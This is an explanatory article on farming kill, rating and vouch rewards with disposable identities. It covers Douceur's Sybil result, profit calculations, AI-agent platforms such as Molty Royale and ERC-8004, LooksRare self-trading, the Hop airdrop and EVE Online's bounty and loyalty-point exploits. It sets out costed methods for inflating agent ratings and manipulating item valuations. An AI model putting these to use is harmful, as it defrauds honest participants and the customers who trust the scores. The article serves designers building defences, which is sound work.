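# Farming kill and reputation rewards with disposable identities

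## How disposable identities are used to collect rewards

Many online systems reward participants for their interactions with each other. A game awards points to a player who defeats another, and a marketplace ranks a seller higher in its listings after good ratings. These rules depend on the two participants being different people or organisations. Where a new account takes almost no money or effort to create, one person can hold both accounts and trigger the reward as often as the system allows.

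An operator can register an AI agent on a platform where agents fight matches and sell services, then register a hundred more to boost it. Each of the hundred lets the first agent kill it in the arena and gives it a top rating in the marketplace. The first agent then has a hundred wins, a hundred ratings that appear to come from satisfied customers, and whatever rewards the platform pays for either. The other agents have poor records, but this doesn't matter to the operator, who never meant to use them again.

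An *identity* is whatever a system treats as one participant, such as an account, a wallet address or an entry in a registry. The *operator* is the person or organisation that controls it. The hundred losers are *disposable identities*, which an operator creates to use up for the benefit of another identity. The agent that collects the rewards is the *main identity*. *Farming* means repeating a rewarded event between one's own identities to collect the reward.

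A *kill*, in the broad sense, is any recorded defeat, removal or punishment of one identity that earns another identity a reward. Examples include a death in a game, a ban for which the reporting user receives a bounty, and a blockchain penalty that gives part of the offender's deposit to whoever exposed the offence. The *kill reward* is the money, points or rank that the winner receives.

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, starts from the ordinary meaning of reputation, the public's opinion of someone. A reputation system turns that opinion into a number or a grade. In the survey's simplest example, each piece of feedback counts as +1 or −1 and the reputation is the sum. The survey distinguishes ratings that people enter by hand from events that software observes, such as the success or failure of an interaction. Some systems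 also pass trust from one participant to the next. An operator with disposable identities can supply all of these inputs.

### Defeats, ratings and vouches

**Defeats.** When one agent beats another, the game server records the winner, the loser and the result. This record is accurate even when the loser meant to lose, but the server cannot detect that intent.

Whether an operator has to put in money to farm a prize depends on who funds it. In Molty Royale, a game by Nexth, AI agents fight until one survives. About a month after its launch in February 2026, it had more than 4.1 million participating agents, according to Digital Today, which spells the name "Multiroyale". Prizes come in Moltz, a token that holders can sell on an exchange. A free room has a prize pool of 1,000 Moltz and no entry fee, so the whole prize comes from outside the players. An operator who filled such a room with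 disposable identities would collect the prize without putting anything in.

In a paid room, each agent pays 100 Moltz, so a hundred agents make a pool of 10,000. The winner takes 8,000 Moltz, plus 160 units of a second token, CROSS. The game destroys another 1,000 Moltz, and Nexth keeps 1,000 for operating costs. An operator who held all hundred seats would pay in 10,000 Moltz and get 8,000 back, so they would profit only if the CROSS were worth more than the missing 2,000 Moltz. If strangers held fifty of the seats, the operator would pay in 5,000 Moltz and get 8,000 for a win, but the main identity would have to beat opponents who were trying to win. Digital Today did not report any farming in the game. The size of a prize is a poor guide to whether anyone can farm it, because some or all of the prize may be the operator's own money. The profit calculation therefore starts from the *outside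 reward*, the part that does not come from the operator's own identities.

A rating records one participant's judgement of another. The most prominent open rating system for AI agents is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard proposed so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another without earlier dealings. It has three public registries, for identity, reputation and validation. Each entry in the reputation registry contains the rated agent, the rater's address, a number with its decimal precision, and two free-text tags that name what the number measures (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). The rater can optionally link to a file with proof of payment.

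The only raters the registry's program rejects are the agent's registered owner and any operator the owner has authorised. It identifies them by address, so the owner can put a little money into a new wallet and rate the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues report a median fee of $0.0027 per rating on Base, one of the blockchains that host the registry. At that rate, a hundred ratings would cost about 27 cents, not counting the small transfers that fund the wallets.

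The main identity makes its money after the ratings arrive, from customers who choose the agent for its score, so the ratings themselves need not come with any payment. Honest competitors lose some business as a result. Suppose five real customers have given an agent an average of 40 out of 100. Adding a hundred ratings of 100 raises that average to about 97. To a reader of the registry, each added rating looks like it came from a satisfied stranger, because it has a valid signature and comes from an address other than the owner's. The missing proof of payment doesn't look suspicious, since hardly any entry has one.

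A **vouch** is a statement by one identity that another deserves trust or admission. The system records who vouched for whom, and sometimes how strongly. The reward may come from the platform, if it gives a bonus for referrals or lets only recommended members earn rewards. It may also come from existing members, who deal with a newcomer they would otherwise have avoided.

A vouch is harder to contradict than a match result or a review of a particular job, because it often doesn't refer to an event that anyone could look up. It also comes from an identity that the system has already accepted. Unlike defeats, vouches can multiply, since an identity admitted through them may be able to vouch for others. Xiong and colleagues counted 957 ratings on Base with the tag "miner-vouch", all positive. That uniformity proves little on its own, because honest members might produce the same pattern if those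 with doubts wrote nothing.

In all of these cases, the system can reward the wrong party even when its record is complete and unaltered. The match happened, the wallet signed the rating, and the member vouched. The error is inferring from these records that two identities belong to two independent parties.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) mentions two other uses for disposable identities: evading punishment and amplifying influence. To evade punishment, an operator drops an identity with a bad record and starts again with a clean one. To amplify influence, an operator uses multiple identities to outvote other participants when each identity gets one vote. Farming differs from both in that one identity's loss, rating or vouch earns another identity a reward.

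### Why a system cannot simply exclude the extra identities

The obvious remedy is to admit each party only once, but *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a system can do little to enforce this without someone to certify who is who. The paper distinguishes an *entity*, the actual party or machine, from an identity, the lasting representation that the entity presents to others. A hash of a cryptographic key can serve as an identity, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, called the forging of multiple identities a *Sybil attack*, a name suggested by a colleague, Brian Zill. The term now usually means one party posing as many in a system that treats each identity as a separate party, and farming is a Sybil attack carried out to collect rewards.

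Douceur's paper is about networks that keep copies of a file on several machines for safety, and it does not discuss rewards. The argument also applies to rewards because it concerns only whether a system can tell two parties from one. The model's assumptions favor the defender, since every message arrives in bounded time and no attacker can block anyone else's messages.

Without a trusted authority, a system can test directly whether two identities belong to different entities only by setting a task that one entity could not perform alone. It might require each identity to solve its own computational puzzle within a minute. Douceur proved two limits on such tests:

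- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant whom the system wants to admit can present ρ identities. If a cheap phone must be able to pass, a server with a thousand times its computing power can pass as a thousand phones.
- If the system tests identities at different times, a single attacker can present any number of them, because the same computer solves one puzzle after another.

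Storage tests partly prevent an attacker from reusing the same resources for identities tested at different times. A system can give each identity a large block of data to store and keep asking for random excerpts, so the attacker cannot free the space. But the test then takes up most of the storage that honest participants came to offer.

Vouching does not fix this. If a system admits anyone whom *q* accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who gets *q* identities past the direct test can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. With *q* set at ten, one attacker with eleven times the minimum resources is certain to succeed. Even an attacker with only the minimum resources can gain extra identities if honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests. The attacker passes the tests of ten honest participants under one name, those of the next ten under another, and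 so on. Among 1,000 honest participants, this yields 100 identities, each with ten honest vouches. In general, the attacker gets as many identities as the number of honest participants divided by *q*, rounded down.

A system could avoid these results only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested every identity at the same moment, and each identity needed more vouches than there were dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur concluded that no large network can meet those conditions in practice.

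Douceur's examples of authorities include the central body that allocates internet addresses and manufacturers that build keys into hardware, but having an authority is not enough by itself. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, and points out that he gave no method for ensuring that each entity receives exactly one certificate.

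How far this applies to AI agents depends on who runs the environment where they interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. At one end, a company that governs every agent in its own system can act as the authority and issue each identity itself. At the other end are what Reid and colleagues call open environments, which nearly match Douceur's model because agents work through public infrastructure and no central body governs them.

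The result rules out a guarantee that fake identities stay out, but it doesn't show whether they earn anything. This matters for rewards because a system can tolerate a thousand disposable identities if each one loses its operator money.

### Why software agents make farming easier

People farmed rewards with spare accounts before there were AI agents, but somebody had to register each account, log in and play badly. Agents remove most of that labour. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit together, puts the cost of another agent identity near zero and assumes that an attacker can create thousands with a program.

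Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Soon afterward, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz announced using a single agent to register 500,000 users there, which was possible because the site did not limit the rate of new accounts (NDTV, *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, 2026). Wiz also found that roughly 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each (Roytburg, 2026). Days later, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million agents and the same 17,000 or so owners. Few owners probably had close to the average number of agents, since Nagli's accounts alone, if Moltbook was still counting them, made up about a third of the total.

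Large numbers of identities do not prove farming either. Xiong and colleagues traced 6,975 agent identities on Base to one account associated with the platform Nookplot. The account had transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. At registration, a service that registers agents for its customers can look like an operator stockpiling disposable identities.

Agents also run in parallel. Molty Royale's instructions for agents, as copied on ClawHub's *MoltyRoyale* page, allow one active game session per access key and require the agent to play continuously and recover from errors without human help. An operator with a hundred keys can therefore keep a hundred sessions going. The game limits account checks and joining to 300 requests a minute per internet address, but moves in a match travel over a separate connection with its own allowance for each agent.

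Disposable identities are harder to spot in an arena for agents than in a game for people, because playing all night at regular intervals is normal for an agent. According to the Molty Royale instructions, most agents there run on plain scripts. Where the reward depends on written reviews, a language model can word each one differently. Nagli said that Moltbook had no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Operators still leave traces, such as a common source of funds for their wallets, but a single disposable identity may not behave unusually.

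Molty Royale's entry rules changed during this period. In the ClawHub copy of the instructions, free rooms require only an access key, with no wallet or signature, but are temporarily suspended. In the April 2026 copy at Implexa's *Molty Royale Agent Skill*, free rooms are open again, but an agent must first have an ERC-8004 identity. Nexth gave no reason for the change in either copy, so it may be unrelated to farming.

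Designers of games, blockchain protocols and marketplaces have tried these main defenses:

- **Reward caps** limit how much a kill or rating can pay, or how often the same identities can earn from each other.
- **Stakes** are deposits that an identity must lock up and can lose. Taking some or all of a stake as punishment for a proven breach of the rules is called *slashing*.
- **Identity costs** require money, work or proof of personhood before an identity can take part.
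- **Account age** rules make a new identity wait before its defeats, ratings or vouches count.
- **Discounting of sources** gives less weight to events that come from identities with little reputation of their own.

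## Calculating whether a reward can be farmed

These defenses work by lowering what an operator earns from each additional disposable identity. A designer can estimate that amount before building any of them:

profit per disposable identity = R − c − B − qH

Farming is profitable if *R* − *c* − *B* − *qH* is above zero. *R* is the outside reward, and *c* is the cost of creating the identity and keeping it until the reward arrives. *B* is the *burned loss*, the value that the defeated identity loses and none of the operator's other identities receives. *q* is the chance that the platform catches the identity, and *H* is what the operator forfeits if caught. The same calculation works for a defeat, a rating or a vouch.

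*Fortytwo* (2025), a design for a network of AI models that rank one another's answers, uses a longer version of this calculation. It compares an attacker's revenue over many rounds with the cost of the entry tests and of the computing each identity needs to keep answering (together *c*), plus the expected slashing (*qH*). In simulations of the network, extra identities were never profitable once the entry tests cost far more than the computing and the network sharply cut rewards for identities that supported each other. That result depends on the network being able to measure mutual support.

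### Why payments between an operator's own identities cancel

Suppose a killer receives ten coins from a victim, whose operator bought them. If the same operator owns both identities, they still have the ten coins. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) defines a player's payoff as the sum of what all the player's identities receive, minus the cost of creating them. In that sum, the victim's loss and the killer's gain cancel out.

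*A Game of NFTs* (2022) applied this accounting to people who traded digital collectibles with themselves. LooksRare, a marketplace for these collectibles, gave out its own tokens each day in proportion to each user's share of trading volume. Two colluding accounts sold one collectible back and forth eight times in under an hour, for a total of about 5,734 ether, Ethereum's currency. Nearly all of that money stayed between the two accounts. They paid about 115 ether ($388,000) in fees and collected tokens worth $1.49 million, for a net gain of about $1.1 million.

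Of the 457 such operations on LooksRare whose accounts claimed their tokens, 80% made a profit. Another 75 never claimed, perhaps because claiming would have cost more than the tokens were worth. Counting those as losses lowers the figure to just under 70%. Some operations failed because the token's price fell suddenly or because other users traded heavily that day, which shrank the operation's share of the rewards. The outside reward can therefore change after the operator has paid the costs.

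LooksRare charged a fee of 2%. The study found no self-trading on Foundation, a marketplace that charged 15%, and suggests the fee may be why. The LooksRare figures make this plausible, because at 15% the eight sales would have cost about $2.9 million in fees, nearly twice what the tokens were worth.

### An arena where each victim earns 25 cents

In an example arena, a fresh agent costs $0.05 and starts with 100 points. The killer takes 10% of the victim's points plus a flat bonus of 5, and a point is worth $0.02. The example assumes for now that the arena burns nothing, catches nobody and lets each victim die only once. Each victim then brings the main identity 15 points, worth $0.30, and the operator makes a profit of $0.25, so a hundred victims cost $5 and return $30.

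Ten of those 15 points came from the victim, which is the operator's own identity, but they still count as outside reward because the arena gave them to the victim for free at registration. They then reached the main identity through the victim. The points would cancel if the operator had bought them or earned them in honest matches.

A rule creates reputation if applying it raises the total points held by all of the operator's identities. A transfer leaves the total unchanged. In the arena, registering a victim raises the total by 100 and the kill raises it by another 5. The operator can't use the 90 points that stay with the dead victim, so *R* includes only the 15 that the killer gains. An operator who registers agents in order to lose with them collects new reward each time, even if the designer sees starting points as a stake that gives newcomers something to lose.

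The arena can remove either source of new points:

| Arena's rules | Starting points that reach the killer | Flat bonus | Outside reward | Profit per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 starting points, bonus of 5 | 10 | 5 | $0.30 | $0.25 |
| No starting points, bonus of 5 | 0 | 5 | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| No starting points, no bonus | 0 | 0 | $0.00 | −$0.05 |

Removing the starting points takes away most of the profit, but the bonus alone is still worth twice what the victim cost. If the bonus is removed too, beating a new victim earns nothing, and the operator loses the five cents. Giving the victim some points first would not help the operator, since the main identity would only get back points the operator already had. However, an honest player also earns nothing for beating a newcomer with no points.

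*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) describes the same problem in networks whose members pay each other for services in an internal currency. If every new user receives some of the currency, creating extra identities has what the paper calls an "obvious benefit".

The calculation has to cover everything an identity does before the operator discards it, because checking only the first kill can badly underestimate the profit. If the arena let the main identity kill the same victim ten times, the 10% share would yield about 65 of the victim's 100 starting points, since each kill takes a tenth of what is left. The flat bonuses would add 50 points. The operator's profit from that victim would be about $2.25 instead of $0.25. Even if new identities started with no points, the ten bonuses would bring a profit of $0.95.

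### Adding losses and penalties

If the arena destroyed a deposit of more than $0.25 at each defeat, the original version would be unprofitable. Destroying the 90 leftover points would not have this effect, because they cost the operator nothing and the calculation never included them as income. An auditor who subtracts them will overestimate the arena's safety.

If the arena's only penalty is to cancel the $0.30 from each victim it catches, *H* is $0.30. The arena would have to catch more than five victims in six to remove the operator's profit of $0.25 per victim. The best evidence on catch rates comes from *airdrops*, in which a project gives free tokens to wallets that meet certain conditions. The classifier in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) found about 92% of the Sybil addresses in its test data. At that rate, the operator would lose about 2.5 cents per victim.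 But if a fresh agent cost one cent instead of five, the operator would make about 1.5 cents per victim at the same catch rate.

A catch rate measured on past data is probably too high for this purpose, since operators can change their habits once they know what the detector looks for. Timing also matters because, according to the same paper, operators usually move the tokens out after an airdrop and abandon the address, so a platform that catches the address later has nothing to take back.

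The penalty is much larger if the main identity loses everything it holds when one victim is exposed. If it holds $30 of points, a catch rate of just under 1% per victim would cancel the profit. An operator can keep *H* small by selling the points often.

### How many identities an operator would create

In the arena, the reward for the hundredth victim is the same as for the first, so an operator who profits from one has no reason to stop. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) proved a similar result for a market where buyers can lower their bills by splitting a purchase among several identities. If each identity has a fixed cost, a rational buyer creates either no fake identities or an unlimited number. The paper notes that a fixed cost is not quite realistic, because each additional identity is probably easier to create than the last.

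When identities share a fixed prize, each one a player adds raises their expected winnings by less than the one before. In an example from Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, the prize is 10, each identity has an equal chance of winning it, other players hold three identities, and each identity costs 0.1. After costs, a player expects to earn 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. Applying their formula to larger numbers gives a maximum of about 6.8, with 14 identities. Adding a second identity remains profitable until the cost per identity reaches 1.5, fifteen times the cost in the example.

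In the networks that Kash and colleagues studied, extra identities make their owner more likely to get paid work. For example, a member might stop volunteering for work after saving five units of currency and have half as many chances to earn as to spend. By their formula, that member can afford about 49% of the services they ask for. One extra identity doubles the chances to earn and raises the share to 83%. Three extra identities raise it to 98%, so a fourth extra identity would add almost nothing. A modest cost for each identity would therefore keep members from creating many.

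However, Kash and colleagues found that the benefit of extra identities grows as more members create them. Members without extra identities get less work, which gives them more reason to create some. An estimate of *R* from a system's first month may therefore be too low a year later.

### Margolin and Levine's critical value

Some goals require many identities, and a designer can compare systems by how many an attacker would need. In *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, Margolin and Levine define a *critical value* for each combination of an application and an attacker's goal. An attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of identities exceeds the critical value.

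The simplest case is a goal worth *V* that takes *k* identities, each costing *c*. The operator's profit is *V* − *kc*, which is positive when *V*/*c* is greater than the critical value *k*. In a vote among 1,000 honest identities with one vote each, an attacker needs 1,001 identities for a majority. At five cents each, the attack costs $50.05 and pays only if winning the vote is worth more than that.

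If the attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the operator pays for the identities either way, the expected profit is pV − kc. The critical value rises to k/p, so a 50% chance of failure doubles it.

This gives a designer two ways to make an attack more expensive. The designer can change the rules so that the goal takes more identities, which raises the critical value, or charge more for each identity, which lowers the ratio V/c. Margolin and Levine propose a recurring fee as one way to do the latter. Neither method requires the system to recognise a fake identity. Margolin and Levine conclude that successful attacks may be expensive in many applications even where nobody can prevent them.

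### Rewards without a price

Many arenas and marketplaces reward people with rank, access or larger jobs, which have no known sale price. An auditor can still calculate what the reward costs to farm and then consider whether anyone would pay that much.

Suppose arena points cannot be sold, but agents above a certain rank get better-paid jobs, and the main identity is 1,500 points short. At 15 points per victim, the operator needs 100 victims, which cost $5. If new identities get no starting points, the operator needs 300 victims, which cost $15. If one extra job at that rank leaves the agent $20 after its expenses, farming is profitable under both rules. If the flat bonus were also removed, no number of fresh victims could supply the points.

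Xiong and colleagues give a formula for the number of ratings needed to raise an agent's average ERC-8004 rating to a threshold. With *n* existing ratings that average *m*, a target of *τ* and a top rating of *v*, the operator needs n(τ − m)/(v − τ) top ratings, rounded up. An agent with five ratings averaging 40 out of 100 needs 25 ratings of 100 to reach 90, which costs about seven cents at the median fee on Base. The median agent they examined needed only one top rating.

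They compared the cost of that single rating on Base with the payments agents had received. Among agents with at least one payment that could belong only to them, the median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost. This gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure profit, because the $0.70 includes business an agent would have won without farmed ratings, and the agent also has to pay for doing the work. The method leaves out many payments, so the true amounts could be higher.

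Past income is also a poor guide to the largest job a farmed score might win. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an automated buyer that turns a global score directly into a payment decision may risk an arbitrarily large sum, because nothing in the reputation system limits the payment. For such buyers, an auditor should base *R* on the largest payment they would make to an agent with that score.

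*MeritRank* (2022) compares the reputation gained from an attack with the reputation the attacker has to earn for it through honest work for others, so the calculation needs no prices. The paper calls a system Sybil-tolerant if that gain has a fixed limit. A designer can therefore compare two scoring rules before any market exists, but the comparison doesn't show whether an operator would find the gain worth the effort.

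### Rewards that start at a threshold

The profit per identity can mislead when a reward arrives all at once. In the rank example, each of the first 99 victims looks like a loss of five cents, and the hundredth brings the whole reward. The auditor has to compare the value of the rank with the total cost of all 100 identities.

The risk of getting caught also builds up over the hundred victims. If each victim has an independent 1% chance of exposing the main identity, the operator has about a 37% chance of reaching the rank. The critical value rises from 100 to about 273, so the rank must be worth about $13.70 instead of $5 to justify the attempt.

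Some thresholds apply to each identity separately. Hop, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, held an airdrop in 2022 for wallets that had made at least two transfers totalling $1,000 or more. The reward doubled at $2,000 and tripled at $3,000. Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, calculated each wallet's profit as its reward minus its fees. Extra volume between two thresholds earned nothing, so the best plan was to stop just above a threshold. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* reports that Sybil addresses similarly keep their balances, typically, slightly above the minimum for taking part.

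An operator could reuse the $1,000 that Hop required by passing it from one wallet to the next, so the cost was the fees. Luo and colleagues examined 150 groups of wallets that users had reported to Hop. In 74 of them, more than half the wallets had taken part in chains of closely timed transfers of nearly equal amounts. At the token's launch price, and before a bonus for early use, each step of the reward was worth about $44. Moving another $1,000 through a wallet to reach the next step was therefore profitable as long as the fees stayed below about 4.4%.

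By their estimate, 104 of the 150 groups would have made a profit if Hop had paid them. The other 46 would have paid more in fees than they earned in rewards. Hop disqualified the reported wallets from this part of the airdrop, so even the groups that would have profited got nothing for their transfers. The figures don't provide a value for *q* because the sample contains only groups that were caught.

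### Figures an auditor must collect

An auditor needs the following for each event that earns a reward:

- The money, points or rank that the event adds to the operator's identities taken together, at a price the operator could actually get when selling in bulk.
- Anything a new identity receives for free, and how much of it another identity can take.
- The number of times one identity can lose, rate or vouch before it stops being useful.
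- The lowest cost of creating identities in bulk and keeping them until the payout, including fees and computing. Gitcoin, which helps projects keep out fake accounts, also counts time and effort in what it calls the "cost of forgery".
- The value each defeated identity loses to nobody in the operator's group, leaving out anything it got for free.
- The share of farmed identities that the platform catches before the payout, and what their operators forfeit.
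- Every threshold at which a reward starts or jumps, the number of identities needed to reach it, and the most that an identity could earn beyond it.

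## Paying less for a kill than the defeated identity loses

Paying the killer only a fraction of what the victim loses makes farming unprofitable, because an operator who owns both identities loses money on every kill. From December 2012 to October 2020, CCP Games used this rule for bounties in EVE Online, a space game whose players build, trade and destroy ships in one shared universe.

### EVE Online's bounties before and after 2012

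Players in EVE can place a bounty on another character. Under the old system, whoever destroyed the target's escape capsule received the whole bounty at once. Engadget's *EVE Evolved* column explained, shortly before that system was replaced, that the target could have a friend or a second character do it. The dead character woke up in a clone that was cheap to replace, so almost all of the bounty was profit. EVE University Wiki's *Bounty Hunting System* describes placing a bounty under the old system as donating money to the target.

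Players also placed bounties on their own characters to move money between them, according to *EVE Online*, Wilde's PC Gamer launch report on the new system. These bounties held no one else's money, so players could profit only by farming bounties that strangers had funded.

In October 2012, *The Retribution of Team Super Friends* (CCP SoniClover, 2012) announced a system that would pay out each bounty in instalments. Each kill would pay about 20% of the value the target had just lost, or whatever remained of the bounty if that was less. Destroying a ship worth 100 million ISK, the game's currency, would therefore pay about 20 million. An operator who controlled both the killer and the target would lose about 80 million overall.

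This rule depends on paying the bounty in instalments. If the first kill had still released the whole bounty, the target could have collected it by losing the cheapest ship in the game. Under the new rule, losing a cheap ship releases only a little money. To collect a 100 million ISK bounty in full, colluders would have to destroy 500 million ISK of their own property.

The low payout also hurt honest hunters, who had to find the target and risk their own ships for a fifth of the damage they did, plus any cargo they could salvage. Six years later, JokerGuy (2018) complained in *Bounty System Enhancements & Overhauls* that the system gave nobody a reason to hunt. Most payouts came from large battles, where the fleet split the money and each pilot got a few thousand ISK for a kill they would have made anyway.

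CCP also paid a higher percentage for killing the characters with the largest bounties. This made those characters more attractive to hunters, but it also reduced what colluders would lose on them.

### How five players farmed a capped reward

Wilde wrote that hunters would never receive more than their victim lost. That holds only if the game values the loss correctly, and CCP had already had trouble doing that in another part of EVE.

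In faction warfare, players enlist in opposing militias. The Inferno expansion, released earlier in 2012, began to award them *loyalty points* for killing an enemy, in proportion to the value of the victim's ship and cargo. Players spend these points on items in their faction's store and can sell the items for ISK. *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012), a forum post by one of the players involved, explains how a small group farmed the new reward.

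The game paid one point for every 10,000 ISK of destroyed value. In Aryth's account, CCP had assumed that a point was worth 1,000 ISK, which would limit the reward to a tenth of the loss. But the group could turn a point into about 2,000 ISK, so the reward was 20% of the loss, the same share that CCP later chose for bounties. The killer and victim had to belong to opposing militias, so the group enlisted dummy characters in both, filled a cargo ship belonging to a character on one side and had a character on the other destroy it.

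A bug made the first version profitable. The game paid for cargo even if it survived the explosion, and the killer could pick up the surviving items and destroy them again. One of the group's items cost 25 points and 25,000 ISK in the store, while CCP's records listed its value as 317,000 ISK. Destroying it should have earned about 32 points, but the bug raised this to 63.5. After subtracting the 25 points spent, the gain was 38.5 points, worth about 77,000 ISK, or three times the item's cash price. Once CCP stopped paying for surviving cargo, the gain fell to about seven points per item, worth some 13,000 ISK. This was less than the cash price, so the operation lost money.

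The group then manipulated the valuation. CCP estimated each item's value from a moving average of its market price, which the group worked out to cover about three months. They picked an item that almost nobody traded and repeatedly bought it at inflated prices. They had tested the method by cycling billions of ISK of orders to themselves. As in the LooksRare trades, moving money between their own accounts was not a real expense. Once CCP's average had risen, they could get the item cheaply, destroy it and collect points for its inflated value. Each point now cost them 81 ISK.

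CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) gives the same basic account. Five players used the exploit for about two weeks before they reported it. Rarely traded items were the easiest to manipulate, but CCP said the method could also work with others. Engadget put the proceeds at five trillion ISK, worth around $175,000, but Prima Games reported that CCP had not verified that total.

CCP took away the points and the items bought with them, and returned the ISK that the five players had invested. Their accounts stayed in good standing because they had reported the problem, and the player who made the report was due the company's usual reward. The five neither profited nor lost money from the exploit. CCP corrected some prices by hand, then changed the valuation to keep it closer to what items cost.

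### The point at which a capped reward becomes profitable

Suppose a system pays a share *s* of the recorded loss *V*, while the operator's identities together really lose *C*. Leaving aside the cost of identities and any penalty, the operator profits when

sV > C, or equivalently V/C > 1/s

If the payout is 20% of the recorded loss, farming is profitable when the recorded loss is more than five times the real one. The threshold is ten times the real loss for a 10% payout and twice the real loss for a 50% payout.

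Aryth's figures far exceed this limit. Each loyalty point stood for 10,000 ISK of recorded loss but cost the group 81 ISK, so the recorded loss was about 123 times their real cost. CCP could not have fixed this by lowering the percentage, because it would have had to pay less than 0.8% of the recorded loss, leaving honest players almost nothing for a kill.

Bounties paid out only money that players had already put in, whereas the game created new loyalty points for every kill. Someone who fooled the valuation could therefore empty a bounty, but could not take more than it held.

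Insurance can create the same gap without any manipulation. Before the new bounties launched, Engadget's column described how a corporation, EVE's term for an organisation of players, might use insured ships to clear a bounty from its own head. The best policy in the game cost 30% of what it paid out. For a ship insured for 100 million ISK, the sums are as follows:

| | Ship costs 100 million to build | Ship costs 90 million to build |
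|---|---|---|
| Ship and insurance premium | −130 million | −120 million |
| Insurance payout | +100 million | +100 million |
| Bounty, at 20% of 100 million | +20 million | +20 million |
| Result | −10 million | 0 |

In the second case, the owner's real loss before the bounty is 20 million ISK, exactly a fifth of the recorded 100 million. If the ship could be built for any less, the corporation would profit by destroying it. According to the column, this was sometimes possible because insurance values lagged behind market prices.

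This was a prediction about a system that had not yet launched. CCP SoniClover had said that the loss formula would adjust for insurance in some way and that CCP was making the valuation harder to manipulate, but would not reveal how. A designer can close the gap by subtracting the insurance payout before calculating the reward. The 90-million ship would then have a recorded loss of 20 million, the bounty would pay 4 million, and the colluders would lose 16 million.

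Anything else the operator gets back has a similar effect. If a 20% reward counts cargo that the killer can pick up afterwards, farming becomes profitable when more than 80% of the value survives. Items in a destroyed EVE ship usually have a 50% chance of surviving, but CCP raised this to 90% for an event in October 2020 (CCP Dopamine, 2020, *Patch Notes for Version 18.10*). A reward that counted surviving cargo could therefore be safe under the usual rules but profitable to farm during such an event.

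Free starting points are an even simpler case. In the example arena from the previous section, a new agent costs five cents and starts with 100 points worth $2. If a defeated agent lost all its points and the killer received 20% of their value, an operator running both would collect 40 cents for an agent that cost five. The rule would appear to leave the pair 80% worse off because it would count the defeated agent's loss as $2, which is 40 times what the operator paid for it.

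A designer therefore has to measure what the operator gave up to obtain the property that the identity lost. This is easiest when the loss is a money deposit that the system holds, since nobody has to estimate its value.

### What happened to the new bounties

About six weeks after launch, CCP Punkturis (2013) reported in *Team Super Friends runs some bounty numbers* that players had placed 1.79 trillion ISK in bounties. Killers had collected 500.2 billion (28%), an average of 3.9 million per kill. CCP was happy with this and took it as a sign that people were using the system.

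At the base rate of 20%, payouts of 500 billion ISK imply at least 2.5 trillion ISK of recorded losses. The figures do not separate real hunts from staged ones, but even if every kill had been staged, the participants would have lost about two trillion ISK more than they collected, provided that the recorded losses were real.

Yet JokerGuy reported in 2018 that many players with a high enough bounty still farmed it themselves. He had no counts, and his co-author, Zander Exvirus, noted that CCP had released none. One reason he gave was that players used second characters to pad their *killboards*, the public records of what each pilot has destroyed. A player who destroys their own ship worth 100 million ISK gets credit for a kill of that value. If the ship's owner has a bounty, the player gets 20 million ISK back. The cap meant that the player still lost money on the kill, but the bounty cut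 the cost of improving their record by 20%.

Killboards can also overstate what a kill cost. According to New Eden Post's *Your Week in New Eden*, the same yearly event let all items survive an explosion in 2019, and players heavily abused this to pad their killboards. A player could destroy their own ship full of expensive cargo, pick up the cargo with a second character and lose only the ship.

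Exvirus suggested paying a bounty only when the destroyed ship was worth at least as much as the bounty itself. Nobody could then profit by killing their own character. But as he recognised, a player whose bounty exceeded the price of any ship they normally flew would be safe from hunters. They might even want a larger bounty for protection.

CCP Games switched off player bounties on 13 October 2020. It said in *Player Bounties & Killrights temporarily disabled* that it wanted to test how servers and players' computers performed in large fleet fights. During a battle, each player's computer kept requesting the bounties on other characters, which caused most of the system's load. CCP did not mention farming. It planned to leave bounties off for about a month and did not refund the money in them.

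The system never returned in that form. In a later forum thread, *Are the bounty program ever returning*, one player described the loss as "No more free isk for blowing up friends and alts" (an alt is a second character). The remark shows what some players thought of the system, but the withdrawal is not evidence that the cap failed.

Paid kills returned in a different form in September 2025. Corporations can now offer jobs that reward pilots for destroying particular players or organisations, according to CCP Games' *Patch Notes* (2025). If the target's second character can accept the job and the payment is larger than the loss, the target can still profit by killing their own first character.

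### Characters with nothing to lose

A cap tied to the victim's loss also deals with a weakness of punishment in online worlds. Raph Koster, a designer of the fantasy game Ultima Online, described this weakness in *So Let's Get Practical* (May 1998). The game had too many players who killed others for fun, and its original design left the players to police themselves, with safe towns as the only other protection. Koster explained that this failed partly because people online can change identity so easily. When players catch an offender, the person behind the character can become someone else, "leaving you holding an empty shell in your jail cell".

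Players also could not keep track of who had done what, so the developers added a system to record it. The first version put different kinds of behaviour on one scale, which made it a poor guide to who was a criminal. Its replacement tracked a single kind of offence. Better records helped to identify an offending character but not the person playing it.

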